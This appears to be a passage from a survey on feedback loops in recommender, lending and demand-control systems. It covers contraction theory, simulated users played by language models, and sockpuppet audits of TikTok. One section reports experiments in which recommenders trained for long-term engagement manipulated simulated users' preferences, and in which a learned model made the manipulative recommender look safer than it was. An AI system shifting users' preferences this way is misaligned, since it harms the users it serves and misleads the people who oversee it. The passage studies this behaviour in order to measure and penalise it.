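Convergence requires a *primitive* graph, in which some fixed number of steps can lead from any state to any state, including back to itself. The two-state cycle is not primitive because an even number of steps always leads back to the same topic and an odd number always leads to the other. If the app repeats the previous day's topic 1% of the time, the graph becomes primitive. Starting from crime on day 0, the probability of crime on day $t$ is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(-0.98)^t$, and the influence of the starting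 topic, $0.98^t$, falls below 1% after 228 days.

Even the strict cycle satisfies equal impact, because everyone's feed averages half crime and half sport. But a tester who checked the feed every second day would see the same topic each time and be misled.

### Controllers that never forget

Utilities and city authorities often steer demand with a program that compares total use with a target and broadcasts a signal, such as a price. One common design is the *proportional-integral* (PI) controller, which responds to the present error and to the running total of past errors. The total keeps growing while any shortfall remains, so the controller keeps adjusting the signal until use meets the target. Fioravanti and colleagues prove that using this running total can make the outcome depend on the starting point forever.

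Suppose that each error is a multiple of one half. A running total that starts at 0 is then always a multiple of one half, and a total that starts at 0.3 is always 0.3 above one. The two totals can never come closer than 0.2, so the effect of the starting point never disappears. The proof covers controllers of this type when users choose from a finite list of actions and the other quantities are rational numbers, as they are on a digital computer. Rounding could make the result less clear-cut in practice.

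The simulated example has ten agents, five of whom should be using a resource at any time. When the signal is well above 5, each of the first five agents is active with probability 97% and each of the other five with probability 3%. When the signal is well below 1, these probabilities are 2% for the first five and 98% for the others. The expected number of active agents is 5 in both situations, so on average the controller registers no error that would move it out of either one.

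Across 2,000 runs, the PI controller kept total use close to the target, so an operator who monitored only the total would have found nothing wrong. But whether a given agent was usually active depended entirely on whether the controller's internal state had started at +50 or −50.

A *lag controller* is nearly the same device, but it multiplies its old total by a number below 1, here 0.99, before adding the new error. The direct influence of the initial total therefore falls below 1% of its original size after 459 steps. In the simulations, the effect of the starting value disappeared, but the controller left a small permanent deviation from the target.

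The proof shows that the two totals never meet, but the gap between them might make only a tiny difference to what anyone receives. Fioravanti and colleagues measured the large difference between agents in the simulation, at step 1,000. Neither the proof nor the simulation establishes that so large a difference would last forever.

A recommender that stores lifetime click counts resembles the PI controller in that it never discards its earliest data. One that gives old clicks steadily less weight is closer to the lag controller. This is an analogy, since Fioravanti and colleagues did not study recommenders, but it is a reason to ask a company whether any part of its system keeps a total that never decays.

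### A thousand simulated households

Zhou and colleagues tested equal impact on a simulated lender. In each of five trials, they created 1,000 households whose racial mix matched the 2002 US census figures for its Black, white and Asian categories. They then ran the loop in yearly steps from 2002 to 2020, drawing each household's income every year from the census figures for its race.

An approved household receives a mortgage of 3.5 times its income at 2.16% interest and spends $10,000 a year on basic living costs. Its chance of repaying rises with the proportion of income left after these costs. Under the paper's formula, a household on $50,000 almost always repays, one on $12,000 repays about 68% of the time, and one on less than about $10,800 never repays.

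The lender approves everyone for the first two years. After that, it trains a new scorecard each year using the household's past default rate and whether its income exceeds $15,000. An example scorecard in the paper gives 5.77 points for an income above $15,000 and subtracts 8.17 times the default rate. A household that earns $50,000 and has defaulted 10% of the time scores 4.953, above the cut-off of 0.4, so it gets a mortgage. The lender then uses the household's repayment record to help train the next year's scorecard.

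Default rates fell over the period, and Zhou and colleagues describe all the household and racial-group curves as "dwindling to a similar level". They conclude that a lender can achieve equal impact while treating people in the same income class equally.

The evidence for this convergence is thin. Zhou and colleagues judge it from the graphs, and do not calculate a contraction factor for this loop or show that it meets the conditions of the theorems. The 19 yearly observations also give only 18 transitions. After 18 transitions, a loop with a contraction factor of 0.9 would still have 15% of its original gap, and one with a factor of 0.99 would have 83%.

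The simulation's design also makes convergence more likely. Because every household draws a new income each year, one that is poor in 2005 may well be comfortable in 2006. Real poverty lasts longer, so real households probably take much longer to escape a bad start.

Equal default rates also do not mean equal access to credit, since a household cannot default on a mortgage it never received. On the example scorecard, anyone with an income of $15,000 or less scores at most zero, so the lender refuses them however well they have repaid. To find out whether the loop excluded poor households, an auditor would also have to check approval rates.

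### Software that estimates the factor

The interconnect toolkit, which Nazarov and colleagues released in 2025, lets an engineer build such a loop from ready-made parts and check it before deployment. It runs on PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, so the AI system can be a neural network. The engineer specifies the controller, the groups of users with their probabilities of responding, and the filter that processes the data before it reaches the system. The toolkit then simulates the loop and estimates $C$. It can also estimate the distribution of outputs after a given number of steps from several starting values, so the engineer can see directly whether the starting value still matters.

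*On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles in the Presence of Non-linear Filters* (2021) extends the theory to realistic components by combining contraction on average with earlier work on the stability of non-linear systems. The extension is needed because a neural network rarely responds in proportion to its input.

The condition has to hold for every pair of states, but a simulation visits only some of them, so a tester can wrongly conclude that it holds. In the earlier feed, which sets each day's share of crime to $3x^2 - 2x^3$, the gap between any two starting shares below 20% shrinks to at most 96% of its size in one step. A tester who sampled only such states would estimate a factor below 1. Yet the gap between the accounts that start at 45% and 55% grows by about half in the first step, and they end up at opposite extremes.

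Nazarov and colleagues call their estimate a "stochastic approximation" and acknowledge its limits. Methods that give guaranteed bounds on how much a neural network can widen a gap work for networks with depths and widths in the hundreds. Other methods scale to networks of any size, but nobody has bounded their error in advance. Nazarov and colleagues also point out that simulation reliably estimates long-run averages when the loop is ergodic, but that the estimates are much harder to interpret when it isn't. A tester who uses simulation to decide whether a loop is ergodic should therefore treat a good result as encouraging evidence rather than a guarantee.

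An alternative is to bound each component separately. According to the toolkit's documentation, the whole loop contracts if every part does. This method avoids sampling but rejects many loops that are well behaved on average.

Whichever method supplies the factor, it describes the modelled users, and an engineer still has to choose those users' response probabilities. In the table of three readers, the app was identical throughout, but a modest change in the reader's habits turned a six-week test into one that could never finish.

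### One signal and one outcome

In the group's basic model, the system sends every user the same signal and observes only their combined response. This fits an electricity price. A personal feed sends each user something different and records each response individually. The lender is in between, because it uses one scorecard for everyone but makes a separate decision for each household.

Testers can still apply the mathematics to a feed by treating one reader and her feed as a complete loop, as in the examples above. Contraction would then imply that her long-run average does not depend on how her account began. It would not imply that her average matches another reader's, because readers with different habits have different maps and probabilities. Predictability is the natural goal for a feed, and equal impact would need a further argument about which readers ought to receive the same outcome.

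An app often should not push all its users towards the same average long-run outcome. A cyclist and a gardener who both get what they want have different feeds, and forcing their averages to match would make the app worse for both. Dividing users into classes, as Nazarov and colleagues do, helps only if someone can say which differences between people justify different outcomes. De Pasquale and colleagues similarly conclude that the best definition of fairness for a recommender depends on how individual users and creators behave over time. They note that a fairness constraint can improve long-run welfare in some conditions, but in others can weaken disadvantaged groups' incentives to improve their qualifications.

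Testers also have to decide what counts as the starting point. In the news model with two endings, the reader's original opinion enters the equation at every step, so it acts as a permanent trait. If testers treated it as part of the starting state, a feed that reflected her convictions would seem to fail the test. The results are most useful when the starting state contains only accidents, such as which story appeared first or what the previous user of a shared tablet watched.

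A long-run outcome can be bad even if it does not depend on the starting point. For example, an app might drive every reader's feed to 100% crime, wherever it began. A long-run average also does not show how much a feed varies over time. In the second row of the table, each reader's feed averages half crime over the long run, but the share on a given day varies about as widely as if every value from 0% to 100% were equally likely. Because the share changes slowly, a reader can spend months seeing almost nothing but crime.

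The objection that users have finite lives is strongest where the response is steep. Suppose a reader clicks on 5% of days when crime makes up less than half of her feed and on 95% when it makes up more, with a rapid but smooth change in between. Her loop satisfies the theorem, because both maps contract and neither probability falls below 5%. Her long-run average is therefore 50% from any start. But a feed that has reached 95% crime drops below half only after about seven skips in a row, which has a probability of less than one in a billion. Any test on a human timescale would find what are, for every practical purpose, two separate attractors.

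### What the EU AI Act asks about feedback loops

European law already contains a less exact duty about feedback loops. *Article 15* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, applies this duty to high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must remove, or at least minimise, the risk that possibly biased outputs will shape the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. The article also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life cycle.

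The article sets no time horizon, specifies no test and does not mention long-run averages. It also addresses bias rather than dependence on the starting point, which is the subject of the theorems. A loop's long-run outcome can be biased against one group even if it does not depend on the starting point, and a loop with two possible long-run outcomes may favour no group. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) connects the duty with a more familiar engineering problem, *distribution shift*, in which the data a system receives in use no longer resemble its training data. A feedback loop can cause such a shift because the system's outputs alter the data.

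The duty does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. For stand-alone systems, the fields concerned include employment, education and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

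The postponement did not change the wording on feedback loops. An ordinary news feed does not obviously belong to any of the listed fields, so the duty is more likely to apply to a retrained scorecard than to the app in these examples.

The 2026 regulation did add one provision that could help testers of both. Under strict safeguards, it lets developers and users of AI systems outside the high-risk category process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". A company would need such data to compare long-run outcomes between ethnic groups, but the provision does not require anyone to make the comparison.

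## Experiments on simulated users

Most real recommenders are too complicated for researchers to derive a contraction factor or a formula for long-run opinions. Researchers can still run them with a *simulated user*, a program that responds to the system's outputs in place of a person. Rossi and colleagues did this for the parts of their model they could not solve, as did Davidson and Ye.

A simulated user needs one rule for how it responds to an item and another for how it changes afterwards. Researchers either write these rules by hand or fit them to records of real behaviour. They then connect the user to a recommender and run many long trajectories. The recommender is usually a research copy, though sockpuppet accounts use the live service. The researchers repeat the runs with a different *policy* (a rule for choosing what to show next given the history) and compare the results.

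Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) simulated compulsive social media use in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*. Each simulated user has a habitual side, which repeats whatever was rewarding before, and a planning side, which looks ahead. A short session on the app can turn into a long one, which may have harmful after-effects. The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. At 100 steps a day, one run would take a person almost three years. It would also be hard to justify giving real people the comparison system, an aggressive recommender built only to maximise engagement.

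With that recommender, users who found most content addictive mostly ended up choosing short-term rewards over their own well-being. Adding a second module, which earned a reward when the user stayed away, made use more balanced, but many users eventually left altogether. Balanced use became more stable when both modules learned from every interaction. "Addicted" here describes a pattern of simulated choices, not a diagnosis. Livella and colleagues wrote the simulated users' rules by hand, so the results apply to people only as far as those rules do.

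### Predicting how a new recommender would change preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed learning how users change from a platform's existing logs. The logs contain the lists each user saw and the items they chose, but not their preferences. The method therefore assumes a formula that links the two. If $u$ stands for the user's preferences and $x$ for an item's features, the probability of choosing that item is proportional to

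$s(x)\,e^{\beta\,x\cdot u}$

where $s(x)$ is the item's share of the list, $x \cdot u$ measures how well it matches her preferences, and $\beta$ sets how consistently she picks the best match.

A neural network estimates the user's current preferences from the history so far. The formula turns this estimate into a prediction of her next choice, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the recorded choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers draw a set of preferences from the estimate, have the recommender produce a list, and simulate a choice from that list. They add the list and the choice to the history and repeat.

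They also need a way to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues name two "safe" baselines and flag large departures from them for investigation. One is the user's initial preferences, which they call very crude because people often change their minds for good reasons. The other is how the user's preferences would develop "naturally", ideally if she could see and consider all the available content. They approximate this with a recommender that picks at random. Random picks are still not neutral, because they will be mostly gossip if the catalogue is.

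A departure is measured by scoring the items the user chose under the new policy according to her baseline preferences. For example, if a feed has shifted a user's interest from cycling to crime news, the crime stories she clicks on score well by her current preferences but badly by her baseline ones.

Checking the method required users whose true preferences were known, so Carroll and colleagues simulated those too. Preferences were directions on a circle, and all users started near 130°. Users chose more predictably near 80° and 270°, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving them there. The network learned from logs of trajectories that were ten steps long. The table gives the results when the researchers used the users' true rules for both training and scoring:

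| What the recommender maximises | Engagement | Same choices valued by initial preferences | Same choices valued by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement plus both baseline scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Training for long-term engagement raised engagement by 31% and drove users towards a single region of the circle. The items they ended up choosing had negative value to them under either baseline. The recommender that maximised immediate engagement also shifted preferences, but much less. Including the baseline scores in the objective prevented most of the shift but reduced engagement by about 30%.

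A real platform would have to rely on the learned user model. When Carroll and colleagues did so, the recommender with the baseline scores still ranked above the one without them. But the learned model gave the engagement-trained recommender 1.28 and 2.05 on the two baselines, although the true values were negative. The learned model therefore ranked the two recommenders correctly but made the more manipulative one look considerably safer than it was.

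Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting that rewards manipulation, and they note that not every real setting will do so. The experiment therefore shows that long-term training can produce such shifts, but not how common they are.

### When the best policy depends on the length of the run

Suppose an app shows a reader one item at each step. A celebrity story is worth 0.6 to her every time. A chess column is worth 0.1 at first, but its value rises by 0.1 with each showing as she learns the game, until it reaches 0.9. Over ten steps, showing only celebrity stories gives a total of 6.0 and showing only chess gives 5.4. The totals are equal after 12 steps, and after 100 steps chess is ahead by 86.4 to 60.

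An app that always showed celebrity stories would have little chance of discovering this. Engineers often judge a learning system by its *external regret*, which compares its total reward with what the best single option would have earned, given the rewards as they were during the run. The reward for chess stayed at 0.1 throughout, so the app's external regret is zero. *Policy regret* compares the app's total reward with what the best policy would have earned, including that policy's effect on the rewards. Over 100 steps, the app's policy regret is 26.4.

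*Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret* (Lindner, Heidari and Krause, 2021) presents a method for rewards that first rise and may later fall. At each step, the method picks the option that could still yield the most reward in the time remaining. It assumes that a rising reward will keep rising at its current rate up to a maximum, and that a falling reward will fall no further.

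One study tested a new method on a simulated recommender in which novelty makes new items more appealing at first, then wears off and leaves only the user's lasting interest. Standard methods did better in short runs, and the new method did better in long ones. A lending simulation based on American credit scores showed the same pattern. In experiments like these, a tester who tries only one run length can easily recommend the wrong system, so comparisons should cover several.

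### Users played by language models

The simulations described so far represent each user with a few numbers. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly simulated users with language models, which can read a product description or hold a conversation. The researcher writes a *persona*, a description of the person to imitate, and asks the model what that person would do next.

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Kaur, Dammu and colleagues, 2025) uses 120 profiles from a dataset built on Amazon reviews. Each profile lists age, gender, occupation, favourite brands, price sensitivity and traits such as how much variety the person likes. A simulated shopper with one of these profiles talks to an assistant in one session and returns in a second for related products. The paper proposes scoring the assistant's suggestions on relevance, diversity and novelty.

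In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested recommenders on simulated users, with each adapting to the other. A language model wrote each user's profile from real purchase records. The simulated user remembered its recent choices and periodically revised its profile based on all its choices so far. Up to 20,000 users each picked one item per cycle for 15 cycles, and the researchers retrained the recommender on these choices after every cycle. They measured how narrow each user's recommendations became and how similar recommendations became across users. Recommenders that generate a code for the next item generally narrowed exposure less than traditional ones that score a fixed list.

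One trait in a simulated user's persona can unintentionally affect another. Designers usually intend a trait such as "very active" to affect only how long the user browses. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) reports that it also changes what the simulated user likes, and that this distorts the satisfaction scores used to judge the recommender.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

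The largest direct comparison of real and simulated users so far is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In it, 451 people and 31 language-model simulators brought the same 165 customer service problems to the same AI agent. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The agent solved 63.6% of the problems for people and up to 77.8% for simulated users, who were more polite, gave more information at the start and complained less when something went wrong. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

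The gap also varies between groups of people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared simulated shoppers with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 31% of Americans. Across all difficulty levels, the average gap was 11.7 percentage points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

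The people in both studies were playing customers with an assigned goal, so they had little reason to give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a language model read everything so far and wrote the customer's next message. The simulated messages closely matched those of eventual buyers, but among people who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the model that it could be bored or impatient did not solve this, because it also made the simulated versions of eventual buyers too reluctant.

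Yang and colleagues' simulated users had to choose an item in every cycle, so a feed would have kept all its users even if it bored them. This matters for any study of long-term use, since leaving is one of the main ways people respond to a bad feed.

Two studies check simulations against A/B tests. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) re-ran 67 past tests of marketing material at a large online shop, with 1,000 simulated customers in each. The simulated effects were much too large. Their direction was right in 70% of cases, but always guessing "positive" would have been right in 57%. The researchers also estimate that repeating the real test would agree with the original only 69% of the time. They conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence that the simulation can predict direction.

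The most recent comparison, by Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *UserArena*, draws on 64,729 real shopping sessions from a large Asian platform. It tests simulators in two ways. In *replay*, the simulator sees a real history and predicts the next action. In *rollout*, it acts freely until the session ends, so each choice builds on its own earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues also simulated one real A/B test of two ranking policies and compared the difference in click-through rate with the true one:

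| Simulator | Correct next actions in replay | Simulated effect as a share of the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' own | 32% | 71% |
| Customer-R1, an earlier trained simulator | 31% | 19% |
| GPT-6-Sol, a general-purpose model | not given | 158% |
| GPT-6-Luna, a general-purpose model | not given | 215% |

The first two simulators predict the next action almost equally well, yet one reproduces most of the effect and the other less than a fifth of it. Accuracy at predicting single actions is therefore a poor guide to how a simulator will behave in an experiment. The comparison covers only one pair of policies, so the simulators might rank differently with another pair.

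### How small errors grow

A small error in a user model can matter more in a closed loop, as with the reader from the section on contraction. Her probability of clicking was 5% plus 0.9 times the share of crime in her feed, and that share settled at an average of 50%. Suppose a simulator uses 7% instead of 5%. Its click probabilities are then wrong by only two percentage points, and a tester would need about 2,400 recorded choices to measure a click rate to within that margin.

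Each click adds to the next day's share of crime, so the error makes the simulated share 0.2 points too high after one day. The loop carries 99% of that gap into the following day and adds another 0.2 points. The gap is 1.9 points after 10 days and 12.7 after 100, and it levels off at

$\frac{0.2}{1 - 0.99} = 20$ points

The simulation therefore predicts a feed with 70% crime when the true figure is 50%. If the reader clicked at the same rate whatever she saw, the contraction factor would be 0.9 and the same error would level off at 2 percentage points. When the effect of a loop's starting point fades slowly, more of the user model's errors also accumulate, and with a factor of 1 this calculation puts no limit on the accumulated error.

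### Logs from a different recommender

A user model learned from logs can also misjudge a new recommender, because the old recommender decided what the logged users saw. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two products. Customers buy the good one 80% of the time and the poor one 20% of the time. The old recommender offered each equally often, so half of the logged customers bought something. Developers often label each logged conversation with its outcome, train the simulator on the labelled conversations, and then tell it which outcome to act out. If they keep the logged mix of outcomes, a new recommender that always offers the good product will sell to only half of the simulated customers, although it would sell to 80% of real ones.

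Longer conversations make this worse. Tennenholtz and colleagues compare how likely each sequence of user messages is with real users and with the simulator, and study the ratio of the two probabilities. If the mismatch varies by at least $\eta$ at every turn, the variance of this ratio after $T$ turns is at least

$(1+\eta)^T - 1$

For $\eta = 0.1$, that is 1.6 after 10 turns and more than 13,000 after 100. By then the simulator produces some kinds of conversation far too often and others hardly ever.

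Users may also change in ways that do not appear in the logs. If an app never shows a reader gardening stories, its logs will contain no sign that she has bought a house with a garden. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) proves that, over a long enough run, the loss is larger when a change affects only actions that the current policy does not take.

### Making the results more reliable

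Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend either describing simulated users only by traits fixed before the conversation, such as low patience, or updating their mood each turn based on the conversation so far. A simulated customer then becomes frustrated only if the agent gives them a reason to. Logs from many different recommenders also help because they show how users respond to a wider range of content.

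Hut and Masoero used data from before each test to correct the effect sizes they got from simulated customers. They simulated customers' behaviour in that earlier period, compared it with what the same customers had actually done, and used the comparison to adjust the results of the simulated test. In 16 experiments, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77.

Testers can also vary the user model and see which conclusions change. Livella and colleagues varied how much simulated users relied on habit or planning, and how addictive they found the content. Simulating users with several language models is less informative if the models share a fault, such as excessive patience. Zhou and colleagues say that agreement between simulators can increase confidence but cannot replace a check with people. They suggest running the full set of tasks with simulated users and a smaller set,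 covering easy and hard cases, with real ones. The human conversations used for this check should be separate from those used to improve the simulator.

For a feed, the equivalent is to let the simulator run freely and compare the result with real trajectories that it did not learn from. This check can only cover as many steps as the real records do. The multi-session histories in UserArena average about ten sessions and 86 actions per user, which is too short to confirm what a simulation predicts for step 10,000.

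Testers should then report only what holds under every user model that passes these checks. All eight simulators that Zhao and colleagues tried on the A/B test predicted the direction of the effect correctly, but their estimates of its size ranged from 0.4% to 215% of the real figure. So a company could have reported which policy attracted more clicks, but not by how much. Hut and Masoero's results are a reason for caution even about the direction.

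## Audits of live platforms with automated accounts

Auditors can also connect a simulated user to the real service instead of a research copy. They open sockpuppet accounts, give each one an interest, and record how its feed changes over days or weeks. The recommender, the catalogue and the other users are all real.

An audit of this kind usually begins with *seeding*, in which the account searches for its assigned subject and watches some of the results to give the recommender something to learn from. The account then opens its feed regularly, and a program decides how to react to each item. Older audits used fixed rules, such as watching a video for longer if it carried certain hashtags. Newer ones describe the item to a language model and ask whether a user with the assigned interest would want it. These models imitate people imperfectly. They also judge a video mostly by its text, although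 pictures and sound drive much of what people watch, as *PersonaAct* (2026) points out.

### Sixty-eight accounts on TikTok

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, by Branislav Pecher and colleagues at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Slovakia, is one of the more detailed audits. They chose four polarising topics (the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change and US politics) and used cooking as a neutral baseline. They assigned each of the 64 main accounts one polarising topic and a stance of "support" or "oppose", with eight accounts per combination. In politics, "support" meant right-leaning and "oppose" meant left-leaning.

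Half of the main accounts, four from each combination, had mixed interests and watched 25 cooking videos, then 25 on their polarising topic. The other half were single-topic accounts, which watched only the 25 polarising videos. In January 2026, the researchers added four both-sides accounts, which watched 25 videos from each side of US politics.

Seeding took one day. After a day's pause, each account scrolled through its feed for up to an hour a day, for 15 days in the main groups and 9 days in the both-sides group. A language model read each video's description and a transcript of its audio. If the video matched the account's topic and stance, the account watched it in full, liked it and bookmarked it. The main accounts did the same with any cooking video, and all accounts skipped everything else after a second or two. In total, the accounts saw more than 80,000 different videos.

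Pecher and colleagues measured three kinds of drift, each a gradual change in the make-up of the feed:

- *Preference-aligned drift* is a change in the share of videos that match the account's interests, including cooking.
- *Polarisation-topic drift* is a change in the balance between the polarising topic and cooking, on a scale from +1 (all polarising) to −1 (all cooking).
- *Polarisation-stance drift* is a change in the balance between the two sides of the topic, from +1 (all support) to −1 (all oppose).

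In the mixed-interest accounts, matching videos soon made up about 70% of the feed, but nearly all of them were about cooking. After three days, the accounts watched another 25 videos on their polarising topic, with almost no effect. Results for the single-topic accounts differed widely by topic:

| Topic | Topic videos shown to the eight accounts | How the feed developed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Mostly unrelated videos, then cooking |
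| Vaccination | 126 | A few topic videos early on, then cooking |
| Flat earth | 735 | More topic videos at first, but cooking ahead after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Politics stayed ahead of cooking throughout |

(An appendix to the paper gives lower counts, such as 3,010 for politics and 472 for flat earth, but in the same order.)

The results for the flat-earth accounts depended heavily on how long the audit ran. An audit that stopped after four days would have reported more and more flat-earth videos in the feed, but by day 15 the feed had moved decisively towards recipes.

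Pecher and colleagues call this a neutralising effect and see signs that TikTok suppresses topics prone to misinformation. They argue that popularity can't be the whole explanation, because vaccination and US politics have similarly popular hashtags but very different results. That seems right, but it leaves out cooking, which is far more popular than any of the four topics. The accounts showed as much interest in cooking as in their own topic. No group simulated a flat-earth believer who skips recipes, so it is unclear whether that user's feed would have become any more neutral.

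The single-topic accounts showed no drift in stance. Political accounts of both kinds mostly received videos from their own side, with occasional videos from the other. Most of the flat-earth videos went to accounts seeded as believers, while accounts seeded with debunking videos saw only about eight each. Accounts seeded with anti-vaccine videos each saw about two videos on vaccination in 15 days, too few to reveal any drift.

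The four both-sides accounts received mainly left-leaning political videos, and their score moved from about −0.7 to −0.8. The paper reports a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ for this preference, meaning that chance alone would almost never produce so large a difference. This overstates the evidence, because the calculation must have treated many readings from the same account as independent. With one reading per account, a test comparing four accounts with four others could not have produced a p-value below 2/70, or about 0.03. The researchers suggest that political news that month may explain the result.

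### Repeating an audit three years later

A finding about a live feed is useful to a regulator only if it still holds when the regulator acts on it. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier audits, mainly Boeker and Urman's, to test whether their findings still held. Davidson and Ye had used Boeker and Urman's results on watch time in their model. Repeating the audits took about nine person-months over a five-month period.

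Much of this work went into getting the audit to run. The published code for one earlier study lacked essential parts, and the link to another's code no longer worked. TikTok had added livestreams and many more advertisements, and it changed the structure of its web pages several times during the new study. It also banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up.

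The auditors ran accounts in pairs, a control and one that differed in a single respect, such as liking certain videos. Each account watched 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. To find out how much feeds differ by chance, the auditors also ran pairs that behaved identically. They measured the similarity of two feeds as the share of hashtags that two videos have in common, averaged over all pairs of videos from the two feeds. Boeker and Urman had found a similarity of 35% between identical accounts. By early 2025 it was 10%, so an auditor now needs to repeat each comparison more often to distinguish a real effect from chance.

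The earlier audits had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos had the most influence. The earlier audits also reported little extra effect from watching more than 75% of a video, whereas in Mosnar and colleagues' study, watching a video four times had a strong effect.

In accounts that expressed their interests by liking videos, the share of videos matching those interests fell at first, then rose sharply after about 1,000 videos and overtook the share in accounts that expressed their interests by watching. Auditors who stopped after 800 videos would have concluded that liking videos on a subject makes the platform show fewer of them.

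The results for likes and follows are in serious doubt. The researchers requested the accounts' records from TikTok under European data-protection law, and the viewing history was almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows made through the website may never have reached the recommender. If so, the difference from the earlier audits may be due to a fault in the website rather than a new algorithm.

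The findings also depended on the measure of similarity. Under the strict hashtag measure, feeds from accounts in different countries were roughly a tenth as similar as feeds from accounts within the United States. Under a looser measure, which counts two videos as similar if they share any hashtag, feeds were about 65% similar across countries and 80–90% similar within the United States.

Audit findings go out of date because the company changes its algorithm, creators upload different videos, and public events alter what is popular. Earlier auditors often did not publish the list of videos their accounts had seen, so nobody can now determine which of these changes mattered most. Mosnar and colleagues recommend running audits continuously to detect changes as they happen.

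### Searching for the interactions that steer a feed

The audits so far follow a few scripts chosen in advance, which cover only a small fraction of the possible interaction histories. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) propose a program that searches for the interactions most likely to lead to a chosen kind of content. An auditor might use it to test how easily a feed can fill with distressing videos about mental health.

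The program scores each video from 0 to 1 on how closely it matches the topic and how negative it is. If the target is (1, 1), it earns a reward of

$R = 1 - \frac{\text{distance from the target}}{\sqrt{2}}$

where $\sqrt{2}$ is the largest possible distance. A video that scores 0.6 for topic and 0.8 for negativity is 0.45 from the target and earns 0.68. The program then uses *reinforcement learning*, which means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. For each kind of video $s$ and action $a$, such as liking or skipping, it keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to expect, and updates it after every step:

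$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)]$

Here $s'$ is the next video, $\alpha$ sets how far one result moves the estimate, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count.

In principle, this could find harmful trajectories that random sampling would almost never produce. However, the estimate depends only on the video on the screen, so the program averages over new accounts and accounts with a month of history, even though liking the same video may affect them differently.

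For the experiments on TikTok, Le and colleagues replaced the learning program with a fixed rule, because the program would need many thousands of videos for each setting, and 1,000 videos take at least eight hours at 30 seconds each. Under the rule, the account liked a video if a classifier was sufficiently confident that it matched the target, and skipped it otherwise. Each run did this for at least 100 videos, continuing until the account had liked at least four of the last ten. The account then skipped the next 50 videos, whatever they were.

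An account that targeted pet videos was shown about three times as many of them as an account that only scrolled, and one that targeted sports videos was shown twice as many. Targeting sad videos on any subject made no clear difference, but targeting sad videos on a particular topic, such as cats or the weather, gave 1.5 to 2 times as many matching videos. For sad videos about mental health, the ratio was 2 when the account stopped liking videos and 3 after it had skipped the next fifty, so fifty skips were apparently not enough to undo the effect of the likes.

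Each of these ratios compares only two accounts, and accounts that behave identically can still receive quite different feeds. The classifier was also correct for only about 81% of videos on whether they concerned mental health and 78% on whether they were negative. The experiments are good evidence that a simple rule can steer the feed towards a topic, but the exact ratios could easily change if the experiments were repeated.

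### What a user can reach in one step and in five

An auditor may also want to know whether a user can steer her feed away from something. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, turn this into a quantity with an explicit horizon. *Future-k reachability* is the highest probability of receiving a given item after $k$ steps that a user could achieve by choosing her reactions:

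$\max_{f_1,\dots,f_k} P(A_{t+k} = j)$

where $A_{t+k}$ is the item recommended $k$ steps from now, $j$ is the item she wants, and each $f$ is a rule for how she rates whatever the system shows her at that step. Earlier versions of the measure considered only one step.

Suppose the news app moves only between related topics, from crime to local news, from local news to parks, and from parks to cycling. If a reader's feed is all crime, the probability of a cycling story at the next step is zero whatever she does, so a one-step audit would classify her as trapped. After three steps, that probability could be close to one.

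A companion measure, *past-k reachability*, describes what the user would be recommended now if she had seen the same items but rated the last $k$ of them differently. This helps distinguish a feed that is narrow because of her own choices from one that would have been narrow anyway. *Stability* measures how much another user could change her recommendations by changing their own ratings.

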